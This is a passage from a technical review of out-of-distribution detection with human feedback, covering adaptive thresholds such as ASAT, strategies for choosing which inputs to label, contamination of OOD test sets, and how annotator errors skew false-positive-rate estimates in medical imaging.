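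Their method starts from an isolation forest, which is a set of random decision trees. Each tree splits the data at random values of random features until every item is alone. Unusual items tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path through the tree marks an outlier. Siddiqui and colleagues give every branch of every tree a weight, initially 1, and add up the weights along an item's paths. With the sign chosen so that a low score means unusual, the score is

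g(x) = Σ_e w_e · φ_e(x)

where φ_e(x) is 1 if x passes along branch e and 0 otherwise. The analyst judges the item with the lowest score, and the detector then updates the weights:

w_e ← w_e − η · y · φ_e(x)

Here y is 1 if the item was of interest and −1 if it was not, and η is the step size, which was 1 in the main experiments. Negative weights count as zero.

Suppose a single tree gives items A, B and C paths of 3, 4 and 5 branches. B shares its first two branches with A, and C shares none. The analyst looks at A first and finds it harmless. The weights on A's branches rise from 1 to 2, so B's score rises from 4 to 6 while C's stays at 5, and the analyst sees C next. If A had been an attack, the weights on its branches would have fallen to zero and B's score to 2, so B would have come next. Each verdict therefore also changes the scores of similar items.

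An earlier method, Active Anomaly Discovery, instead solves an optimisation problem over all the verdicts so far each time a new one arrives. The method penalises weights that rank an interesting anomaly outside the top 3% or a harmless item inside it, and it keeps the weights close to their starting values. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) applied it to isolation forests, where it sometimes found twice as many anomalies as the same forest without feedback. The simpler update did about as well or better on five of six datasets and slightly worse on the sixth. *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) describes Active Anomaly Discovery's use in astronomy, where it adjusts a detector to an expert's own idea of an anomaly.

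Feedback did not always help. On a harder group of tests built from the Abalone dataset, the simple update found slightly fewer anomalies than using no feedback. On some tests built from the Spambase email dataset, learning only from the interesting anomalies worked better than learning from every verdict. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out a gap in the theory behind the update. The theory guarantees that, in the long run, the average loss is almost no higher than with the best fixed set of weights chosen in hindsight, but the loss is only a stand-in for finding anomalies quickly.

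These methods solve an easier problem than OOD detection in a clinic. The analyst has a fixed collection and wants to find as many anomalies as possible in the time available. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) notes that several strategies for choosing what to show an analyst aim to maximise the number found. Nobody checks the items that the detector ranks as ordinary, so the number of anomalies among them remains unknown. A clinic needs that number because it determines the FPR.

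### Retraining the score and resetting the threshold

ASAT, the system of Yamada and colleagues, retrains the score and still tries to keep the FPR below the limit α. Its goal is to choose the score g and the threshold λ together:

maximise TPR(g, λ) subject to FPR(g, λ) ≤ α

People label flagged inputs and a random fraction of accepted ones, as in the fixed-score system. ASAT then repeats four steps:

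1. It waits until people have found enough new OOD inputs. In the main experiments this number is 100 at first, then 500, and finally 1,000.
2. It trains a new score and a provisional threshold on all the OOD labels so far and a stored set of ID examples.
3. It discards the provisional threshold and finds a safe one for the new score, using the estimated FPR plus a margin.
4. It deploys the new score only if that score accepts clearly more ID examples than the old one.

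The score is a small two-layer network that takes the existing classifier's features as input. Because the classifier itself does not change, retraining takes little compute, but ASAT cannot recover information that the features lack. If dogs and cats have almost the same features, as in the small experiment by Li and colleagues, more labels will not help the network separate them.

Step 2 has to replace the TPR and FPR with something smoother, because both are counts and a tiny change to the network usually leaves a count unchanged. ASAT replaces each count of "above the threshold" with a sigmoid:

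σ(g(x) − λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(g(x) − λ)))

With κ = 50, as in the experiments, an input that scores 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.99 of an acceptance, and one that scores 0.01 above it counts as 0.62. The network can then learn by gradient descent on

−TPR + β · FPR

where both rates are the smooth versions and β is 1.5.

This loss does not limit the FPR, so step 3 is necessary. Training will raise the FPR whenever doing so raises the TPR by more than 1.5 times as much. In the earlier Gaussian example, with ID scores centred on 5.5 and OOD scores on −6, the loss is lowest at a threshold of 0.31, where the FPR is 5.7%. If the two means were only two standard deviations apart, the FPR at the lowest-loss threshold would be 11.5%. The provisional threshold is therefore less safe when OOD inputs are harder to recognise.

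Step 4 protects against replacing the old score with a worse one. The improvement in TPR must exceed twice a margin of error, which comes to about 3 points with 10,000 ID examples and a 20% chance of error. The network has already trained on these ID examples, so it will perform somewhat better on them than on new ones. This overestimate is fairly harmless, because a score that accepts fewer ID inputs than expected takes more of specialists' time but does not let more unknown diseases through.

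### What retraining gains and what it risks

Yamada and colleagues tested ASAT with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a 5% limit on the FPR, and OOD images from CIFAR-100 or from a mixture of similar datasets. Both ASAT and the fixed-score system kept the FPR below 5%. When both started from the energy score, ASAT's TPR was more than 40 percentage points higher by the end. This TPR was close to that of a reference network trained in advance on labelled ID and OOD images.

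The 40-point gain is partly due to how poorly the energy score performs at such a strict limit. ASAT stops using the original score once it has trained its own network, so its final performance depends mostly on the features and the labels. A hospital that already has a good score for its own unknown inputs would gain less from ASAT. ASAT also outperformed fixed scores with ImageNet as the ID data and a larger network.

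ASAT starts more slowly because its margin has to allow for several scores instead of one. In the experiments, this makes the margin 30% wider for the same number of labels, so reaching the same width takes about 1.7 times as many OOD labels. People label everything until the first threshold becomes usable. Retraining more often speeds up learning, but each additional score widens the theoretical margin slightly.

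The paper also compares ASAT with an ordinary ID-versus-OOD classifier of the same size, retrained equally often on the labels. The classifier learned to separate the two kinds of input, but its FPR rose above 5%. Because the classifier had no safe threshold or audits, this result confirms that a system needs a safe threshold but doesn't show that ASAT's loss produces a better score. A fairer test would use the classifier's output as a score and apply step 3 to it.

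The most serious risk appears when the unknown inputs change. In one experiment, the OOD images switched from photographs of scenes to CIFAR-100 halfway through. ASAT's FPR at first exceeded the limit by more than the fixed score's did, then fell back below 5%. ASAT had the higher TPR both before and after the change. Yamada and colleagues attribute the larger violation to the network having specialised in recognising scenes.

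A score that is better at detecting known OOD scans can be more dangerous when a new disease appears. Suppose a retrained score separates OOD scans of a known disease from ID scans by 4 standard deviations, while a fixed score separates them by 2.5. With each threshold set for an FPR of 5%, the retrained score accepts 99% of ID scans and the fixed score accepts 80%. Then a new disease replaces the known one, and both scores separate it from ID scans by 2 standard deviations. The retrained score now accepts 64% of the new disease's scans and the fixed score accepts 13%. The retrained score accepts more because its better separation of the known disease allowed a looser threshold.

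Using only a window of recent labels shortens the violation but limits the TPR, as it does with a fixed score. The window's length also determines how soon the network forgets. If the old disease returns to the hospital after its labels have left the window, the network may have to learn it again from new labels.

### Using the same labels twice

In the experiments, ASAT estimates the FPR of a new score from the same OOD labels that trained it. This makes the estimate too low, because training pushes the scores of those inputs below the threshold. A network that memorised 1,000 of them could score them all below the threshold, giving an estimated FPR of zero, however it scored new OOD inputs. The same problem arises when a nearest-neighbour detector is calibrated on its own training examples.

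The margin does not cover this error, because it accounts only for random variation in which inputs arrive, and its proof requires the score to be fixed before the labels come in. With 5,000 OOD labels, the margin used in the experiments is about 1.9 points, so the system will accept a threshold with an estimated FPR of 3%. If the FPR on new inputs is 3 points higher than on the training labels, the true rate is 6%, which exceeds the limit.

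The theorem in the revised paper therefore covers a different version of ASAT. When this version trains a new score, it keeps using the old score and threshold while it calibrates the new score on only the inputs that arrive after training. It switches to the new score once it has a safe threshold for it. Until then, the old score still decides which inputs people label, but the audit weights correct for that. With high probability, the FPR stays below α through every change of score, as long as the OOD distribution stays the same.

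Yamada and colleagues state that their experiments use the other version, with reused labels and a smaller margin, and they leave open why it works so well. One likely reason is that a small network on fixed features has limited capacity to memorise thousands of labels. The risk should be greatest early on, when there are few labels, and after a change if the window is short. A larger network would also increase the risk.

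The safe version would be much slower. On the Gaussian example, ASAT needed about 500 OOD labels before its first threshold was usable, even with the smaller margin. If each new score needs 500 fresh labels, a system that retrains after every 100 will have trained several newer scores before the first has a usable threshold. With the proved margin and a grid of 1,000 thresholds, the first score alone would need about 29,500 OOD labels, more than the roughly 20,000 OOD inputs in a whole experiment.

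The betting method of Xu and colleagues would help a great deal. With δ = 0.2, about 160 fresh labels could be enough for it to approve a threshold that no labelled OOD input exceeds, provided the bets are small enough to allow for the weight of an audited input when p = 0.2. A hospital could then retrain the score after every few hundred OOD labels and still have a proven limit on the FPR. Nobody seems to have tried this combination.

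### Which inputs to label

Most of ASAT's labels are used to control the FPR. Training a better score may take far fewer labels, especially if people label the most useful inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du et al., 2025) tests this on a stored set of wild data containing ordinary ID images, ID images with added noise, and images from new classes. SCONE uses the same mixture. A person labels k of these images, naming the class or marking the image as belonging to none.

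The k images are chosen using SAL's filtering score, which is high for images with unusual gradients. SAL treats high-scoring images as OOD without checking them, whereas here a person looks at them. This helps because noisy ID images can also have large gradients, and a person can usually see that a noisy photograph of a car is still a car.

The classifier then learns from the original ID data and the labelled images of known classes, including the noisy ones. A detector learns to separate the original ID data from the images marked as new. One round of labelling was enough for good results.

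The next table gives results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and textures as the new classes. Textures make up 10% of the wild data, and noisy images make up 50%. The first row shows SCONE, which uses no human labels.

| Labels | Which images people label | FPR@95 | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (SCONE) | 37.2% | 85.6% |
| 100 | Nearest the 95% ID boundary | 41.7% | 85.1% |
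| 100 | Highest gradient scores | 22.2% | 86.6% |
| 500 | Highest gradient scores | 7.5% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | Random | 9.5% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | Highest gradient scores | 4.9% | 90.3% |
| 2,000 | Highest gradient scores | 3.6% | 91.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from having labels at all. A thousand random labels lower the FPR@95 by about 28 points compared with SCONE, and selecting them by gradient lowers it by less than 5 more. Some of the 28 points may come from the different training method, since SCONE was not designed to use labels. Selection is still worthwhile, because 500 selected labels work better than 1,000 random ones, and selecting all 1,000 roughly halves the errors that remain with random labels.

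Labelling the 1,000 images with the most unusual energy scores gave an FPR@95 of 10.9%, slightly worse than choosing images at random. The usual advice in active learning, the study of which examples to label, is to pick those the model is least sure about. Labelling images near the boundary follows that advice, but with 100 labels it did worse than SCONE did with no labels.

Much of this comes from how many new-class images people found. Among the 100 images with the highest gradient scores, 43 were textures and the other 57 were noisy images of known classes. Among the 100 nearest the boundary, only 6 were textures, which is too few for a detector to learn much from and fewer than the 10 or so that a random sample would contain. When Bai, Du and colleagues split 500 labels between the two methods, the FPR@95 fell from 16.1% to 8.1% as the share chosen by highest score rose from 10% to 90%.

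This comparison doesn't show whether a single boundary image improves the detector more than a single extreme one, because the two sets contain different numbers of textures. Textures are also far-OOD. In a clinic, the scans with the most unusual gradients might be damaged files or scans of the wrong body part, while scans of a dementia that resembles Alzheimer's fall among the ordinary ones, so people who label only the most extreme scans might never see a case of it.

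The paper's theory doesn't help with this question because its main theorem bounds the classifier's error on images such as the noisy ones, not the detector's FPR. As printed in the main text, the bound also includes at least twice the largest possible loss, so it cannot rule out any error rate.

### Labelling where known and unknown inputs mix

Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *AHA*, look for a region between these extremes. If people label only the most extreme inputs, many of their labels confirm what the score already indicated. If they label inputs near the ID boundary, they mostly find known classes. AHA aims for the point where inputs from known and unknown classes are equally common. With a high score meaning ID, it is the threshold λ* that maximises

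(known-class inputs above λ) − (new-class inputs above λ)

The known-class inputs include the noisy ones. The threshold λ* is also where the current score makes the fewest total mistakes, because each known input it rejects and each OOD input it accepts lowers the difference by one. In the Gaussian example, with 10% of inputs OOD, λ* is about −3.3. At the 95% threshold of −1.08, only 17% of inputs are OOD, so someone labelling there would find about five known inputs for every OOD one.

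AHA uses half of its labels to estimate λ*, which is unknown in advance. It starts with the whole range of scores, asks a person to label a randomly chosen input in that range, and narrows the range as the labels indicate which side λ* lies on. This is a binary search with noisy answers, since a single label reveals little about the mixture at that score. AHA uses the other half on the inputs closest to the estimated λ*, split evenly above and below it.

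*AHA* tested its method with 500 labels on wild data containing 30% textures and 40% noisy images, ordered by energy score. Its FPR@95 was 4.7%, compared with 8.5% when labeling the most extreme images and 9.5% when labeling those near the boundary. The most extreme images included 413 textures but only 87 images of known classes, so the classifier learned little about noise. AHA selected 264 textures and 236 images of known classes, and also had the best accuracy on noisy images. Starting from the true λ* would have given an FPR@95 of 4.8%, so having to search for it barely affected the result.

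AHA's advantage over labelling extreme images shrank as the number of labels grew. With 2,000 labels, the FPR@95 was 2.0% for AHA and 2.6% for labelling extreme images. The advantage also depends on the score used to order the images. The next table combines results from the two papers for 1,000 labels, with textures again making up 10% of the wild data. Random labelling gave an FPR@95 of 9.5%.

| Score used to order the images | FPR@95, most extreme images | FPR@95, AHA |
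|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Gap between the top two classes | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Entropy | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| Top probability | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Energy | 10.9% | 6.4% |

AHA does better with four of the five scores and slightly worse with the gradient score. It seems most useful when the available score is mediocre, since even the energy score then does better than random labelling. This helps in practice because a developer can't tell beforehand which score will suit the unknown inputs.

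AHA may help little when unknown inputs are both rare and hard to recognise. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD and their scores centre on 1.5 instead of −6. Known and unknown inputs would then be equally common only at a score of about −15, four standard deviations below the OOD mean, where there are almost no inputs. The search would end there, and people would label the strangest inputs after all.

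Neither way of choosing labels can replace the audits, because people rarely label inputs that score well inside the ID range. Both papers set their final thresholds with the 95% rule, which does not limit the FPR.

### When the next unknown is different

The low error rates in these papers share a weakness, because the OOD images that people label in the main experiments come from the same collection as the OOD test images. For collections without an official test set, Bai, Du and colleagues put 70% of the images into the wild and validation data and tested on the other 30%. An FPR@95 of 3.6% therefore means that the detector recognises more textures after seeing labelled textures. The results on noisy images have the same limitation, because the labelled and test images contain the same kind of noise.

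This probably matters a great deal, because both WOODS and the detectors that Lee and Kang fitted to labelled OOD images lost most of their advantage when the OOD images came from a different collection. Human labels identify with certainty which current inputs are OOD, but they add no information about future inputs. ASAT's larger violation after a change fits the same pattern.

ASAT also relied on OOD data that a new user would not have. Its learning rates, the sigmoid's steepness and the value of β were chosen by searching for the best combination on labelled ID and OOD datasets, and the same settings were then used in deployment. This probably matters less than the overlap between labelled and test images, because the settings are few and may suit many datasets.

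Testing a retrained score on the same kind of unknown it was trained on is reasonable for some uses. If a hospital keeps receiving scans of one disease that its classifier does not cover, it needs to recognise that disease. With enough labels, it could also add the disease as a new class, as in the open-world loop of Bendale and Boult. But this test does not show whether the score would detect a disease that nobody has labelled yet.

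A system could keep its original score as a second check and accept an input only if it passes both. In the earlier calculation, a retrained score accepted 64% of a new disease's scans. If scans also had to pass the original score, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ID scans, the system would accept at most 36% of the new disease's scans and at least 94% of ID scans. The hospital's miss rate for the new disease would stay far above a 5% limit until specialists had labelled enough of the new scans, but the number missed in the meantime would roughly halve.

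## How reliable human judgements of in or out are

Every method that learns from specialists' labels relies on those labels being right. The test sets used to measure detectors also depend on correct human judgements, because someone has to decide that none of the test images shows a known class. We know something about how often people get this wrong in test sets because others have rechecked their decisions.

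### Known objects in OOD test sets

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet, looking for objects from its 1,000 classes. They found a lot of ID contamination, meaning ID objects in test sets that are supposed to be entirely OOD. ID objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places (scenes), 57.0% from Species (living things), and 25.6% from Textures. These figures exclude images they could not judge, at most 6.7% of any sample.

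Some of the contamination is categorical, meaning a class in the test set overlaps with an ImageNet class. Places has a class called "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fall under ImageNet's "mushroom". Comparing class names catches only some of these overlaps. Images labelled "police dog" mostly show German shepherds, for instance, but WordNet, the database behind ImageNet's classes, doesn't connect the two.

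Incidental contamination depends on the individual photograph. The sky is not an ImageNet class, but a photograph of the sky may contain a plane. Similarly, a photograph of a table knife often includes a plate, and a photograph of a striped texture may show part of a zebra.

A detector that recognises the zebra will accept the image, and the benchmark will count this as a false positive. If a share c of the test set is contaminated, then

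measured FPR = (1 − c) · (share of truly OOD images accepted) + c · (share of contaminated images accepted)

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of images with known objects and rejects all other images. Its measured FPR on Species would still be 54%.

Contamination also lowers the scores of better models more. Suppose a strong detector accepts 90% of contaminated images and 10% of truly OOD ones, while a weak detector accepts 40% and 30%. On Species, the strong detector would have a measured FPR of 56% and the weak one 36%. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and was scored lower for it than a weaker ResNet-50 that recognised nothing.

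Removing the contaminated images lowered the FPR on Species by 25.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had made the difference between the two scores look smaller than it was. The next table combines the contamination rates with later results from Rozumnyi and colleagues for EVA02-L, the strong ImageNet classifier. The images in the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) come from the larger ImageNet-21k.

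| Test set | Images with a known object | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

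Over all 11 sets in this comparison, the average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. Individual rows are rough, because some cleaned samples are small (151 images for SSB easy) and each entry uses whichever of 21 detectors did best. But the two studies agree closely. In the Species row, images with known objects account for about 84% of the apparent false positives, and Bitterwolf and colleagues reported more than 85% for a different strong detector.

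The same problem occurs outside image classification. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that object detection test sets meant to contain none of the known classes included people, one of those classes. In *A comparative study of deep learning for cortical lesion MRI segmentation*, medical experts reviewed places where a model had marked a multiple sclerosis lesion and the annotators had not. Up to half of these "false positives" were real lesions.

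### Rechecking the images that fit no class

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues published a search for the opposite mistake, OOD images in a dataset that is supposed to be entirely ID. They used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had just relabelled in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). The relabelling left 2,597 images without a class. Annotators marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain.

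Two new annotators examined each of the 2,597 images independently, with five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which could name either an ImageNet class or something else;
- reverse image search, which sometimes found the original photograph and its source;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
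- the ImageNet classes that earlier annotators had often chosen when they corrected that original label.

Two annotators each labelled an image OOD, ID or ambiguous. To label it OOD, an annotator had to find no ImageNet object anywhere in it and name what it did show. If the two gave the same label, it was final. Otherwise, they reviewed the image with a third annotator and marked it ambiguous unless all three agreed.

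| Earlier verdict | Images | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

Trained annotators had explicitly marked 474 images as showing no known class, and the recheck confirmed fewer than half of these labels. Some of the reversals may be due to a change in the labelling rule. Volkov and colleagues asked their annotators to label only objects that stand out at first sight, whereas the recheck counted an object anywhere in the image.

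The 43.2% figure also makes the annotators look less careful than they were. They wrongly labelled 197 of more than 48,000 ID images as OOD, an error rate of about 0.4%. Truly OOD images are so rare in ImageNet that even this small rate produced almost as many wrong OOD labels as right ones. A hospital that sees few unknown diseases would have the same problem.

The recheck covered only images to which the earlier annotators had assigned no class. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not review the other 47,403, which would include any image of an unknown animal mistaken for a known one. The true number of OOD images is therefore uncertain. Volkov and colleagues estimate that 3.8% of the validation images, or about 1,900, show no ImageNet class. The 655 certified images are 1.3% of the total, and adding every ambiguous one would raise this to 3.3%.

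### How detectors did on the certified images

The 655 certified images form the test set Fi-ImageNet-1k. In just over half, the object is closely related to the class in the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Other labels are odder, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky.

Detectors accept most of these images as in-distribution. EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 65.0% on them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, the clean test set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 supervised classifiers with 21 detectors each, and the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, for DINOv3-7B with a relative version of Mahalanobis++. With only 655 images, the margin of error is almost four points, so the 0.6-point difference between DINOv3-7B and EVA02-L is too small to be meaningful.

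The lower limit of 51% in the paper's abstract is below 64.4% because it also covers vision-language models, while 64.4% is the best result for supervised classifiers alone. One vision-language model, SigLIP2-g, had an FPR@95 of 71.8% when it used only the names of the known classes. NegLabel lowered this to 51.2% by adding negative labels from WordNet and GPT-5.4. Adding the true names of the unknown objects lowered it to 6.0%, but the abstract omits this result because a deployed system would not have those names.

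These rates are weak evidence of how often a detector would miss unknown objects in general. Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of unknown objects that people had checked and accepted as examples of known classes when ImageNet's creators collected the photographs. The 980 ambiguous images that were dropped, which even well-equipped annotators could not settle, may be harder still.

The classifiers may have learned some of the same mistakes, if ImageNet's training images include tayras labelled "weasel". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this effect in a collection of 400,000 document images. The collection's labels contain frequent, systematic errors, and a model trained on them becomes confident in the wrong labels. Whatever the cause, the detectors made mistakes on the same images as the people who checked ImageNet, which matters a great deal when human labels set a threshold.

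### What label errors do to the threshold

The adaptive threshold is set as if every human label were correct. Yamada and colleagues assume that the labels come from experts and leave correcting errors to future work. The calculations below show what can go wrong when labels are incorrect, using the Gaussian example with 20% of inputs OOD and an FPR limit of 5%. They assume that people have labelled enough inputs for the statistical margin to be negligible. With correct labels, the threshold is 0.58 and the TPR is 89.1%.

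Suppose people call 5% of ID inputs OOD, whatever their scores. These make up 0.8 × 5% = 4% of all inputs, compared with 20% that really are OOD, so one OOD label in six is wrong. The system then estimates the FPR as

(5/6) · FPR(λ) + (1/6) · TPR(λ)

Even if the true FPR were zero, this estimate would exceed 5% whenever the TPR was above 30%. The threshold therefore rises to 7.62, where the TPR is 29.8% and the true FPR is 0.03%. Specialists would then have to read 70% of ordinary scans.

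Labelling errors lower the TPR more when OOD inputs are rarer. If only 2.5% of inputs are OOD, the same 5% error rate lowers the TPR to about 8%, and a 1% error rate lowers it to 18%. If OOD labels were wrong about as often as in the ImageNet recheck, the TPR could not exceed about 10%, assuming the mislabelled images had typical ID scores.

Now suppose people make the opposite mistake and call half of the OOD inputs above the threshold ID. If the true FPR is f, people correctly label only f/2 of the OOD inputs above the threshold, along with all 1 − f below it. The estimate is

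(f/2) / (1 − f/2)

which equals 5% when f = 0.1/1.05, or 9.5%. The threshold falls to −0.76 and the TPR rises to 94.1%.

The more dangerous labelling error is calling OOD inputs ID, because it is harder to notice. The detector then accepts nearly twice as many unknown diseases as it should, but the system appears to be doing well because the measured FPR is 5% and specialists have less to read. If people instead call too many ID inputs OOD, a hospital will soon notice that its specialists are reading many ordinary scans. Collecting more labels won't reveal the first error, because the margin allows only for chance. Audits won't either if the auditors make the same mistakes.

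Human errors on flagged inputs also matter in their own right. If a specialist mistakes a flagged scan of an unknown disease for Alzheimer's, the system treats the scan as ID, and the limit on the detector's FPR does not cover this error.

The harm from labelling errors depends on the scores of the mislabelled inputs. The measured FPR is 5% in every row of the next table.

| Labelling error | Threshold λ | TPR | True FPR |
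|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| 5% of ID inputs called OOD, at random | 7.62 | 29.8% | 0.03% |
| The 5% of ID inputs with the lowest scores called OOD | 0.22 | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| Half of all OOD inputs called ID, at random | 0.58 | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| Half of the OOD inputs above the threshold called ID | −0.76 | 94.1% | 9.5% |

If people miss OOD inputs at random, the threshold does not move, because the same share of OOD labels is lost above and below it. If they miss more of the inputs above the threshold, the estimated FPR is too low. People may well make more mistakes there, since an unknown disease that resembles Alzheimer's is likely both to get a high score and to mislead a specialist. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k show that this can happen. If people missed 80% of the OOD inputs above the threshold instead of half, the true FPR would be 21%.

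### How often experts agree

An error rate of about 5% is realistic for an easy task. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), people looked at a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and picked out those that belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their AUROC was 95.9%, which for yes-or-no answers means that the false-positive and false-negative rates averaged about 4%. The task was easy because the CIFAR-10 classes are everyday things such as cats and trucks.

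Medical images can be much harder to judge. In *Neuroradiological differentiation of white matter lesions*, six raters looked at brain scans from 21 patients with multiple sclerosis and 21 with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. They were right 80% of the time. For a classifier trained only on multiple sclerosis scans, the Fabry scans would be OOD, and these raters would have called 15% of ID scans OOD and 25% of OOD scans ID. If errors occurred at random at those rates in the Gaussian example, the TPR could not exceed about 11%.

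Studies often report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.45 for the six raters. It is more informative than simple agreement when one answer is much more common than the others, as "ID" usually is. If 98% of scans are ID, two people who call everything ID will always agree and never find an unknown disease. In *Explainability of a Deep Learning Model for Mediastinal Lymph Node Station Classification*, three experts agreed completely on 81.6% of images, but their kappa was only 0.53.

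Agreement between experts on dementia seems to depend on what they can see and what they have to decide. In *A 3D deep learning model to predict the diagnosis of dementia*, four readers used only PET brain scans to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies, mild cognitive impairment and normal ageing, and had a kappa of 0.19. In *Neurological Disorders in Central Spain, Second Survey*, 27 neurologists read patients' medical histories and had a kappa of 0.76, but their task was easier because they only had to choose between dementia, mild impairment and normal cognition. Judging whether a scan shows an unfamiliar dementia is more like the PET task.

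People agree even less when nobody has defined what they are looking for. In *Automated quality control of small animal MR neuroimaging data*, five experts with at least five years of experience searched MRI scans of small animals for bad-quality images without step-by-step criteria. Their average kappa was between 0.1 and 0.2. A hospital that asks its specialists only whether a scan "looks unusual" might get similar results.

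### Reducing label errors

Asking several people helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because people tend to find the same cases difficult. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. For the Fabry patients, given how often each of the six raters was right, the share that all six recognised would have been about 18% if their mistakes were independent. It was 33%, which suggests that their mistakes were concentrated on certain patients, although 21 patients is a small sample. In the PET study, the consensus of four readers was right 57% of the time, against 56% for the best reader alone. Voting can remove careless mistakes, but the majority will still be wrong if an unknown disease looks like Alzheimer's to everyone.

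Choosing annotators carefully also helps. For *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset*, 47 ophthalmologists took an exam on photographs of the retina and only 15 passed, with scores between 80% and 87%. Those who passed graded images in groups of three, with a kappa of 0.75. The groups disagreed on about 42% of the images and sent these to senior experts, which makes the method expensive. A hospital could more easily afford it for the audited scans alone, where a missed OOD input does the most harm.

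Written definitions help where people disagree about what a class includes. The errors in RVL-CDIP recur because nobody specified the boundaries between its categories. Volkov and colleagues expected to settle their definitions in advance, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. They revised the definitions as they went and are now rechecking images people had already labelled. A hospital that changed a rule would also have to recheck its old labels, or its estimated FPR would mix two definitions of OOD. But any mistake in a shared definition affects every image of that class.

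Models can catch some human mistakes. When GPT-4o's labels differed from those of trained annotators on a set of difficult ImageNet images, the annotators accepted the model's label about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models do better together than either does alone, but they warn that a model's suggestions may influence the annotator. That risk is especially serious for calibration. If specialists see that the classifier gives Alzheimer's a high confidence score, they may be more likely to agree, and their mistakes will then fall on the OOD inputs that the detector accepts. It would be safer to hide the classifier's answer until the specialist has given theirs.

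Automated searches for wrong labels are weakest on near-OOD inputs. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests one such search on a dataset with 1,000 classes, after deliberately changing some of the labels. The search found 97% of the wrong labels that named a random species but only 49% of those that named a related one.

Annotators also need a way to say that they don't know. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), an earlier relabelling effort asked five crowd workers about each image and marked about 11% of images as unclear because the workers did not reach a consensus. Researchers can drop such images from a test set, but dropping them from calibration is risky. Suppose people label 1,000 inputs OOD, of which 50 score above the threshold, and label another 40 inputs ambiguous, all of which score above it. The estimated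 FPR is 5% without the ambiguous inputs and 8.7% if they all count as OOD. Counting them as OOD is more cautious and suits a clinic, where a specialist would probably want to see a doubtful scan.

If a hospital knows how often its specialists make each kind of mistake, it can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for people who check a model's answers, and it works equally well for OOD labels. Let s be the share of OOD inputs that people call OOD, e the share of ID inputs that they call OOD, and r the share of all inputs in some group that they call OOD. The true OOD share of that group is

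(r − e) / (s − e)

Applying this separately to accepted and flagged inputs gives a corrected FPR. In the Gaussian example with e = 5% and no missed OOD inputs, the correction recovers the true FPR of 5% at the threshold of 0.58. But it is very sensitive to e. The hospital will estimate the FPR at 8.4% if it believes e is 4%, and at 1.3% if it believes e is 6%. Overestimating e is dangerous because the system will then lower its threshold too far.

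A hospital could measure these error rates by giving its specialists scans with known diagnoses. In *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment*, neuroradiologists judged whether each of 50 MRI scans from people with dementia showed Alzheimer's or another dementia. A correction based on these error rates would still assume that specialists recognise a new disease as often as the diseases in the test, which may not be true.

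Wrong labels can also affect a threshold set from ID data. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied conformal p-values when the ID calibration set contains a few OOD inputs. These inputs usually have low scores, so they make other low scores look less unusual, and the detector flags too few inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 3% contamination, a detector meant to flag 1% of ID inputs flagged only 0.5%. A clean calibration set would have let it detect 55% more OOD inputs.

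Deleting the lowest-scoring 3% of calibration inputs removed too many, because some were really ID, and the detector then flagged 2.7% of ID inputs. Bashari and colleagues instead had the 50 lowest-scoring inputs labelled and removed only the OOD ones. The detector then flagged 1.0% of ID inputs and detected 52% more OOD inputs than before, nearly as many as with a clean set. So labelling a few of the lowest-scoring inputs can repair an ID calibration set, if the labels are right.

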